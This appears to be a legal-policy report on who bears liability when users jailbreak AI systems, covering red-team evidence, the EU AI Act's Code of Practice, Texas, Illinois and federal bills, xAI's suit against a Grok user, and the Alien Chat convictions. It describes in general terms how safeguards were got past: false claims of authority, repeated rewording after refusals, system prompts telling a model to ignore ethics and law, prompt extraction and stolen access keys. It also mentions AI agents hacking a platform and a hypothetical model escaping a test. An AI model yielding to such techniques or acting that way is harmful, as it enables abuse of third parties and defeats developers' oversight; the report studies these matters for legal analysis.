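A red-team report can prove both that a developer looked for weaknesses and that it knew about one. Suppose Alder's testers discover on 3 March that users can get past the filter on sabotage software by claiming professional authority. If Alder releases a fix on 6 March and a retest confirms that it works, the report is very good evidence of care. If someone at Alder instead marks the problem "accepted" without giving a reason, and Cole uses the same technique in June, the report may be the strongest evidence against Alder.

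A developer that works through the Hand formula before release does what negligence law expects, but an internal memo comparing the price of a filter with the price of injuries could look callous to a jury. The standard warning is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a Ford Pinto caught fire after being hit from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the jury heard how little various improvements would have cost. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

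A company would not solve the problem by avoiding tests. A comment in the 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, which Mukherjee and Chang quote, charges sellers with knowledge of "what reasonable testing would reveal". A company that never tested would also have no evidence of care.

A developer can reasonably decide not to fix a jailbreak if it produces only information found in ordinary textbooks, or if the fix would block thousands of nurses asking about overdoses. The developer should write down its reason when it makes the decision, because an explanation first given after a lawsuit is much less convincing.

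### Easily defeated safeguards as evidence of breach

Mukherjee and Chang would let courts use an AI system's features as evidence about the people who built it. Courts would infer the builders' intent from the system's goals, what they should have foreseen from its predictions, and how much care they took from its safety design. On this view, "brittle" safeguards that users can easily circumvent are an unreasonable design choice if stronger ones were feasible, and failing to red-team for jailbreaks is strong evidence of breach. Mukherjee and Chang argue that red-teaming remains the industry's standard of care even though, in January 2025, the US government withdrew its 2023 executive order on AI, which had promoted the practice.

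This weakens the circumvention argument, because the developer's account of how the user got through becomes evidence against the developer. If Alder says that Cole got through by claiming to be a safety inspector, the obvious reply is that the safeguard should have withstood such a simple lie.

One successful jailbreak is weak evidence of brittleness, however, since a safeguard that failed once in 100,000 attempts may have been very good. Mukherjee and Chang cite Wei and colleagues' explanation of jailbreaks to show that such failures are predictable. But Wei and colleagues also found that the attacks worked on models whose developers had red-teamed them extensively, so a failure does not prove a lack of care. The claimant has to show both that the safeguard was easy to defeat and that a better one was available. FAR.AI's comparison of competing models would be useful on both points.

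Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they suggest that a developer cannot claim ignorance of any risk reflected in its training data, though they leave the limits of this rule to the courts. Large models learn from much of the public internet, so the law would treat a developer as knowing about almost every danger described there. A more workable standard is whether reasonable testing would have revealed the risk.

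### Rane's presumptions

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour, while the companies that could do so have little incentive to find out. Rane would therefore change who has to produce the evidence, as some areas of law already do by shifting the burden of proof to the party with more information. Under this proposal, courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions carry a significant possibility of harm to people. Regulators would presume that users will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI, and that developers need incentives to test their systems and share the results.

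A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough analyses of its model's behavior, having independent testers examine the model on a representative sample of real uses, making the data and code behind the tests available for checking, and requiring a review before anyone used the model for a new purpose. Companies that did this would be safer from lawsuits, and the rest would be "fully exposed".

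The proposal would help a claimant who cannot see what happened inside the company, but it fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A developer could try to use the first presumption in its own defence, arguing that unpredictable behaviour is by definition unforeseeable. Rane answers that developers, unlike consumers, know to expect unpredictable behaviour. The second presumption is very broad for a general-purpose chatbot, because questions about medicines, electrical wiring and mountain walks all carry some danger.

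A representative sample of real uses would also contain very few skilled attackers, so a model could do well on it and still be easy to jailbreak. Developers would need adversarial tests too, but publishing every failure would give attackers a list of techniques to try. Rane would allow companies to share data and code privately with trusted testers when trade secrets or national security are at stake. The same exception would make sense for jailbreaks that still work.

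Rane also says, incorrectly, that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models might go wrong. System cards such as the one for Claude Fable 5 contain extensive test results. A better criticism is that each company chooses which tests to run and which results to emphasise.

Rane's example of blaming the user is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. In 2025, the jury found Tesla liable but put two-thirds of the fault on the driver. The verdict shows that blaming the user may fail as a complete defence and still reduce what the company owes.

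### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

European law sets out some of a developer's duties in advance. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission can now demand access to leading models but has only 36 people in its evaluation unit.

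Few companies have these duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 calculations, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the chapter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. A deployer such as Birch, which only builds a support assistant on somebody else's model, would not normally be covered. The Act's separate robustness rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

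The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet the Article 55 duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate method. Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code lists jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. They must also account for how they release the model. A company that publishes its model's weights will therefore find it hard to rely on trained refusals, which users can easily remove.

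The testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers the company expects, and they must check whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguards. When a signatory decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case the safeguards fail. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and give some independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

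Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and what the limits of its safeguards are. The report resembles a safety case and has the same weakness. Each company proposes and defends its own standard of "sufficiently robust", because the Code doesn't specify how much effort a jailbreak must take or how often one may succeed.

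The Code is also narrower than the lawsuits. It requires every signatory to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. It mentions public mental health and non-consensual intimate images only as examples a company should draw on when looking for other systemic risks. A developer could follow the Code carefully and still do little to stop the kind of images at issue in the Grok cases.

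Following the Code does not prove that a developer took reasonable care. The Code itself says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance even with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards, the EU's official technical standards, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models.

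American courts also treat compliance with safety rules as evidence rather than a complete defence, unless a statute gives it more weight. Under section 4(b) of the product liability *Restatement*, courts consider compliance when deciding whether a product is defective, but they may still find a defect. European rules could still influence American courts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the Code appeared that it might shape what people around the world expect of leading AI developers. A claimant could then use the Code to show which precautions were practical, particularly against a company that had promised to take them.

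Breaking safety rules may affect a developer's liability more than following them does. Under Article 10 of the EU's new product liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The developer can try to rebut that presumption, but following every rule does not create a presumption that its product was safe. Courts have yet to decide whether the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act count as such safety requirements.

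## Statutes and bills that would excuse the developer

A legislature can make the user's misuse or the developer's care a complete defence, even where courts would otherwise hold the developer liable. Texas has done so, but only for cases the state brings. An Illinois bill would have protected the largest developers from most claims over catastrophes, and a 2025 proposal would protect certified developers from most claims over user misuse. Several newer measures would instead make developers easier to sue.

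### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if another person uses its AI system in a way the chapter prohibits.

Unlike the circumvention argument, this defence does not require a developer to prove that it had safeguards or that the other person defeated them.

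The same section also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes there has been a violation, through testing (including red-teaming), by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes compliance with the framework as a defence in its own right. The statute's wording seems narrower, since it ties the framework to the internal review. A company that followed the framework but never discovered the violation would probably have no defence.

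In a negligence case, the best evidence against a developer can be a red-team report it ignored. Under the Texas act, the same report could be a complete defence, because section 552.105(e) requires the defendant to discover the violation but does not mention fixing it. A court might hesitate to read the section that literally. Fixing the violation does matter before a suit is filed, because the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent another.

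Most developers whose models are jailbroken would not need the defence, because nearly all the chapter's bans that apply to private companies require intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Ferraro and Saber point out that the intent requirement already protects companies that do something prohibited by accident. A developer that trained its model to refuse a request will rarely have intended the answer a jailbreaker got from it.

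The ban on systems that make child sexual abuse images or unlawful deepfakes is narrower still, because it applies only if the developer's "sole intent" was to make or distribute such material. Sole intent would be hard to prove against the maker of a general-purpose image generator such as Grok, even if the maker deliberately kept the safeguards weak, as Virginia alleges.

The chapter also leaves unclear when "another person" uses a system in a prohibited way. Apart from some rules for government bodies and health care, it restricts developing, deploying and distributing AI systems, and does not forbid a private individual to use a chatbot for a bad purpose. Cole's sabotage of the warehouse was surely illegal, but it probably did not break this chapter. The defence makes more sense when a deployer is at fault. If Birch had turned Alder's model into an assistant designed to encourage crime,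 Birch would have broken the chapter, and Alder could have blamed Birch.

The defence applies only to "an action under this section", which means a suit by the attorney general for civil penalties or a court order. The penalties can reach $12,000 for each violation the company could have cured, $200,000 for each one it could not, and $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. Under section 552.105(c), the court also presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. This presumption covers only care "as required under this chapter".

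Whether the act affects ordinary tort suits depends on an oddly worded sentence in section 552.101(b), which provides that the chapter is not a basis for private suits "for a violation of this chapter or any other law". A developer would have only a weak argument that the last four words rule out private suits over AI in general, because the sentence limits what people can do with the chapter, and a negligence claim does not depend on the chapter. Texas courts are also reluctant to read a statute as abolishing older rights to sue. In *Cash America International v. Bennett* (2000), the state's supreme court let a customer bring ordinary tort claims against a pawnshop even though a statute regulated pawnshops in detail.

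American courts often let an injured person prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute, but the sentence would probably make it hard for a claimant to use chapter 552 that way.

Section 552.105(e) would therefore not protect Alder if the warehouse owner sued it for negligence in Texas. It also would not protect Grok's maker from Ashley St. Clair's claims of negligence and defective design, even if a Texas court hears them. A developer could still offer its compliance with the NIST framework as evidence of reasonable care, as it could before the act.

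### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would have freed the developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, from liability for "critical harms". The exemption would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

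The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) sets out the definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

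The bill would have protected developers in some jailbreak cases but not others. If a user jailbroke a model, made a biological weapon with its help and killed 150 people, the victims' families could not have recovered damages from the developer for ordinary carelessness. If a user guided a jailbroken model through a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would probably have had no protection, because the attack involved no such weapon and a human directed it. The bill would not have affected the existing suits over suicides, shootings and sexual images, because none of those incidents was large enough.

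The threshold would have produced strange results. If a developer carelessly left a jailbreak open and somebody used it to make a chemical weapon that seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue for negligence. With 100 injured, none could recover without proving that the developer acted recklessly or intentionally. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the victims would need evidence such as a red-team report that the company had read and disregarded.

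In return, developers would have had to do fairly little. The safety protocol had to describe matters such as tests, risk thresholds and monitoring, but the developer could redact parts of it to protect trade secrets. A developer could also comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Merely agreeing to be bound would have helped a developer defeat a claim in Illinois over a hundred deaths, though in Europe even following the EU's Code of Practice is not conclusive.

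OpenAI supported the bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified for it and warned against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed it, objecting to a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

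In Munis's article, two law professors criticised the bill. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped to write bills that would increase developers' liability, called its approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave developers almost complete protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. American courts have not yet put frontier AI in that category, so her comparison may overstate what victims would have lost. But victims would also have lost ordinary negligence claims, which is a lot to give up in return for two documents.

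PPC Land reports that by mid-April Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief for developers. OpenAI then formally withdrew its support and endorsed compulsory outside audits in written testimony of 12 May, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, suggested that the company had noticed a shift in the debate about regulation.

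SB 3444 appears to have stalled. It was in a Senate committee in late March, and in May the legislature passed a different measure, SB 315. SB 315 requires annual independent audits of how frontier developers manage safety (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it before the governor signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Like red-team reports, these audits could help either side in court.

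### Ball's exchange of oversight for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more demanding exchange. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify it and audit it once a year. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour (legal protection for anyone who meets stated conditions) from all tort claims for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

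The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate because the developer had broken the standards. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. The protection would apply even if the user circumvented nothing and the model granted a harmful request at once. It would not cover accidents in which nobody misused the model. Ball thinks the developer probably should be liable if, for example, a model escaped from a test and started defrauding people.

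Ball mainly argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a telephone, and he argues that society deals with such misuse better through statutes and regulation. He also doubts that foreseeability can limit liability for AI. Since people use intelligence in everything they do, almost any misuse of an intelligent machine is foreseeable, and the developer could be responsible for an enormous range of human wrongdoing.

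Neither point is fully convincing. A chatbot can write the fraudster's words, while a telephone company only carries them. A developer can also refuse a request in a way that an electricity supplier cannot. The argument from foreseeability works better against strict liability than against negligence, because a careful developer is not negligent no matter how many misuses it could foresee.

Ball replies that negligence would in effect be strict liability for open-weight models, because a developer can always protect a hosted model better. That is a real risk, especially with a jury that has just heard about a terrible injury. But a court should compare the precautions with the benefits of releasing the weights, and could conclude that the release was reasonable.

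Ball's practical complaints about lawsuits are stronger. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they create few precedents. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and claimants have a reason to sue the richest company involved instead of the most blameworthy. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. He also fears that one bad ruling could set back American AI companies in their competition with China.

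Critics of such a safe harbour can object that it would weaken the incentive to take care. In the earlier example, a $300,000 filter would have prevented $1.8 million of harm a year, so negligence law required Alder to install it. With Ball's protection, Alder could leave the filter out and save the $300,000, unless its certifier required the filter. Weil objected similarly to SB 3444, telling Politico that companies need "the threat of liability" to worry about the risks.

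Ball answers that certifiers would demand more than the ordinary standard of care. If they did, the system could work better than lawsuits, because an auditor can require a filter before anyone is hurt, without waiting for a victim who can afford to sue. But a certifier might miss something that a court would notice, since its annual audit could easily take place before a new jailbreak became public, whereas a jury would consider what the developer knew on the day of the injury.

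The proposal also leaves some victims without compensation. If Alder were certified and Cole were bankrupt, the warehouse owner would bear the whole $400,000 loss even if Alder had been careless. None of the seven elements in Ball's outline includes a fund for such victims. The vaccine programme he praises does include one. Congress set up a system to pay the injured at the same time as it limited suits against manufacturers.

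American nuclear companies pay into shared insurance pools, which covered about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to PPC Land. Legislators could add something similar for AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggests requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. A certified developer that contributed to a compensation fund would have a much better claim to protection from lawsuits.

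Certifiers might also become too lenient with the companies they certify, because developers would choose their own certifier and a lenient one could attract more business. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated.

Ball's proposal includes a safeguard against this. If the commission finds that a certifier has been negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer certified by that body then loses its protection. This would give a careful company a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since another customer's disaster could leave both exposed to lawsuits. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt. If three of the largest AI companies used the same certifier, the commission would hesitate to strip all three of protection, and the companies would know it. And unless the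 loss of protection applied to past injuries, victims of the disaster that revealed the certifier's negligence would still be unable to sue for ordinary negligence.

### Measures that go the other way

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on the same day as the Texas act. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people.

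AB 316 therefore barely limits the circumvention argument, because a developer who makes that argument is blaming a person. Suppose Cole wanted only to blank a display panel, but the assistant's program stopped the compressors. In California, Alder could not defend itself by saying that the assistant had done this on its own. It could still argue that Cole's deliberate misuse led to the damage and ask the jury to assign him most of the blame. AB 316 will matter more when there is no user to blame, as in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

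The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would help claimants more. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product by classifying AI systems as products, and it would let injured people and government lawyers sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Developers could not use their terms of use to escape liability, much as under the EU's new directive. But claimants would still have to prove causation, so a developer could continue to blame a jailbreaker.

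In autumn 2026 Hawley joined Chris Murphy, a Democrat, in proposing to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The proposal followed a Senate hearing on 30 September at which Hawley said that AI developers should face product liability standards, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

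According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators aim to hold both makers and users liable for misuse. If both can be liable for the same attack, proving that the user broke through the safeguards would not by itself clear the developer. The developer's criminal liability would depend heavily on what knowledge or intent the law required.

The CLAIM Act, drafted by House Democrat Lori Trahan, is aimed more directly at people in the warehouse owner's position. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it as draft legislation.

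These federal proposals are unlikely to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Congress could also override state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked it to stop states from regulating AI development, though it is uncertain whether such a law would affect ordinary tort claims.

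On 8 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes, according to Perry (2026), *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida. Uthmeier has accused OpenAI of facilitating the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

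The proposal covers companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The Munich court used a similar idea when it held OpenAI responsible for copied lyrics. The developer of a hosted chatbot has this control and keeps most of it after a jailbreak, but the developer of an open-weight model controls only the design and training. Florida would need to decide whether partial control is enough, and whether a company that took every reasonable precaution should still pay when a user jailbroke its chatbot.

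### The measures compared

| Measure | Status | Who is protected | On what condition | Against which claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, section 552.105(e) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers and deployers | Another person used the system in a prohibited way, or the defendant discovered the violation by a listed means | Attorney general's suits under chapter 552, not tort suits |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Apparently stalled in 2026 | Developers of frontier models | No intentional or reckless harm, and published safety documents | Civil claims over "critical harms" |
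| Ball's safe harbour | Proposed in 2025 | Certified developers | Compliance with the certifier's standards, and no recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Tort claims over misuse by others |
| California AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Nobody | None: it removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Applies to claims for harm caused by AI |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Nobody | None: it creates a federal product liability claim | Applies to claims over defective AI systems |
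| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced in autumn 2026 | Nobody | None: it adds civil and criminal liability | Applies to hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Nobody | None: it makes suits by third parties easier | Applies to claims against AI developers |
| Florida's penalties | Proposed in September 2026 | Nobody | None: it targets companies with "practical control" | Applies to crimes in which a chatbot took part |

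## The user's own liability and how damages are divided

A user who defeats a chatbot's safeguards and harms someone can be liable to the victim, and sometimes to the developer too. Whether the user's liability reduces what the developer owes depends mostly on how the state divides damages between wrongdoers. In some states, the developer pays only for its own share of the fault. In others, the victim can collect all the damages from the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the user.

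### xAI v. Harwood

xAI sued Terry Harwood in a federal court in Texas on 14 July 2026. Police in South Carolina had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities, uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors, and kept rewording his prompts after Grok refused to turn them into sexual images. According to The Next Web, he had not publicly responded when the suit became public.

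The suit is mainly a contract claim. xAI says Harwood broke its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and it wants unspecified damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). The company also alleges "significant legal risk and reputational damage" and wants the court to declare that he broke the terms (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*).

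xAI also relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses and legal costs if somebody else sues it over the user's conduct. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out that there was no sign that Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so it was unclear what he would have to cover.

Even a valid indemnity would not prevent a victim from suing xAI. The company would have to pay any damages first and then try to recover the money from Harwood. It might not be able to recover damages owed for its own negligence. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company can pass on the cost of its own negligence only if the contract specifically says so. The clause in the complaint covers claims "in any way related to" the user's access to Grok, but it does not mention negligence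 by xAI. If Texas law governs the contract, that omission could defeat much of xAI's claim against Harwood.

The complaint also says that in 2026 xAI suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for suspected abuse. It says the reports led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300. These figures, which are xAI's own, show that it detected a great deal of suspected abuse, but not how often Grok refused a request or how useful the reports were. A woman in a separate suit alleges that xAI reported her stepfather but sent only the original photograph of her, not the images Grok had made from it.

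Techdirt's Mike Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be held responsible for unlawful acts, but he objects to the suit. Elon Musk had publicly praised a Grok image of himself in a bikini while other people were using Grok to digitally undress strangers, and the complaint doesn't mention the company's role in promoting such images. The Next Web adds that the suit gives the public a defendant other than xAI while several courts are considering whether xAI is responsible.

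These are good reasons to doubt that Harwood alone is to blame, but they would not excuse him if the allegations are true. The complaint could even help a victim who sues xAI, because it describes a safeguard that failed when requests were reworded. The court does not appear to have ruled on xAI's claim by early December 2026.

### Whom the terms of use bind

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had not sued for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley doubted that many of the terms would hold up in court. A developer first has to show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepts by ticking a box and refuse to enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. Many chatbots use something in between,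 a notice near the sign-up button saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms.

xAI has lost two cases in California because of such a notice. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided on 13 August 2026, a user complained that Grok had disclosed private information, and the company tried to move the case to Texas under its terms. Goldman (2026), in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, explains that the notice was in small, pale text at the bottom of the sign-up page, below a line for people who already had accounts. The judge reasoned that new users would stop reading at that line. In October another Californian judge reached the same result in *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, a dispute about subscriptions, according to Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*.

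These rulings do not bind the Texas court, but Harwood could make the same argument if he saw a similar page. The argument would be weaker for him than for Skaggs, because someone who opened several accounts and received repeated refusals had more reason to know that rules existed. xAI could avoid the problem with future users by adding a tick box.

The same company has had more success with the terms of its social network, X. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York judge enforced them against a user who had clicked "Got it" on a notice of changes. Goldman doubts that "Got it" signals agreement, and notes that Chen had no lawyer. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that a rent-payment website could rewrite at will without telling its users. A developer that relies on a ban on jailbreaking may therefore have to prove which version of its terms the user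 accepted.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In the warehouse example, Alder's terms might give it a claim against Cole, but the warehouse owner never agreed to them, so they cannot limit the owner's claim against Alder. Even if the owner had an account for some other purpose, the terms would not help Alder unless they clearly covered this dispute.

xAI has nevertheless used its terms against people who appear in Grok's images. In the San José class action, it says that three claimants accepted X's terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. KQED reports that one of them joined in 2009, when the terms did not let X bind users to later versions. According to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, the company argued that Ashley St. Clair accepted its terms when she asked Grok to delete images of her. It had updated those terms the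 day after she said she would sue. Her lawyers call xAI's suit against her "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

The argument about deletion requests is unattractive, because a victim trying to limit the damage has no real choice about using the tool. In any case, the dispute is about where she may sue, and a clause choosing a Texas court does not make her responsible for a stranger's prompts.

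### Minors and unfair terms

Minors can usually cancel their contracts. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets them do so before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, with some exceptions. A developer that sues a 15-year-old for breaking its terms may therefore have no contract left to enforce. But minors remain liable for harm they wrongfully cause, so cancelling the contract would not defeat a claim by someone they had injured.

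Courts can also refuse to enforce particular terms in an adult's contract. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a company cannot use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, deliberate injury or violation of the law. California courts may also strike out a term that is unconscionable, which usually means that the customer had no real chance to negotiate it and that it is unreasonably one-sided. A court could well find that a customer's unlimited promise to pay a trillion-dollar company's legal bills is unconscionable.

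European consumer law is stricter. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those limiting a business's liability for a customer's death or injury. A court applying this test could enforce a ban on jailbreaking even if it refused to enforce the accompanying indemnity.

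Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law can override an American developer's contract claim if the claim amounts to control over copying, and that developers generally do not own what their models write. They think courts are more likely to enforce a ban on harmful uses than a ban on training competing models, because the ban on harmful uses protects the public. The developer would still have to prove how much the breach cost it.

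### Hacking and anti-circumvention law

A developer might prefer to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they are allowed to reach; they must enter part of a computer that is closed to them. Henderson and Lemley conclude that it would be a stretch to call a reworded prompt hacking, because the user only asks a question that the model answers. Other scholars argue that a refusal closes part of the model, and that getting past it could count as unauthorised access.

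The user's liability is clearer when they use someone else's credentials. In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139, which allegedly used customers' leaked access keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft says they bypassed the safeguards and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. A federal court in Virginia issued interim orders that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's claim would be strong even if its content filters were poor, because the group had no right to the access it gained with the stolen keys.

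*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, involves both kinds of conduct. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, alleged that a competitor used another doctor's credentials to gain access and then used prompts to extract the service's hidden instructions. The alleged use of credentials fits a hacking claim, while the alleged extraction is better suited to trade secret law. For a trade secret claim, OpenEvidence would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the instructions secret, and the competitor would have a good defense if any user could obtain them by asking. The complaint does not settle whether extracting a system prompt is unlawful in itself.

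Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a guardrail is such a lock, since ordinary users sometimes get past one by accident. The US Copyright Office likewise decided in 2024 that bypassing guardrails was not circumvention under this section. Developers would also be reluctant to argue that their guardrails protect copyrighted works inside the model, because rights holders are suing them on the theory that the models contain such works.

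### The Alien Chat convictions

Some people who bypass a model's safeguards run a business on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, they had written system prompts telling another company's model that it could ignore morality, ethics and law.

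The app had 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (around $520,000). Of 12,495 chat excerpts from 150 paying users, 3,618 (about 29 per cent) contained material that counted as obscene under Chinese law. The defendants' review system checked the descriptions of the app's characters but not the conversations.

They appealed. The defence says the prompts were meant to make the companions livelier, and that the underlying model tended to produce explicit replies anyway. The appeal court postponed its hearing to get expert evidence on how far the prompts caused the output. The experts could compare the model's replies with and without those prompts. An expert could test a jailbreak in a similar way, by removing the wording that disguises the request.

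HaystackID calls the defendants developers, but in this report's terms they were deployers. They had defeated the safeguards themselves, so they could hardly blame their customers for doing it. The company that made the model could argue circumvention more convincingly against them than against most users, because they profited from every conversation. Its argument would be weaker if it had kept supplying the model after learning how they were using it. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, has questioned whether those who merely help should go to prison when the users face no charge.

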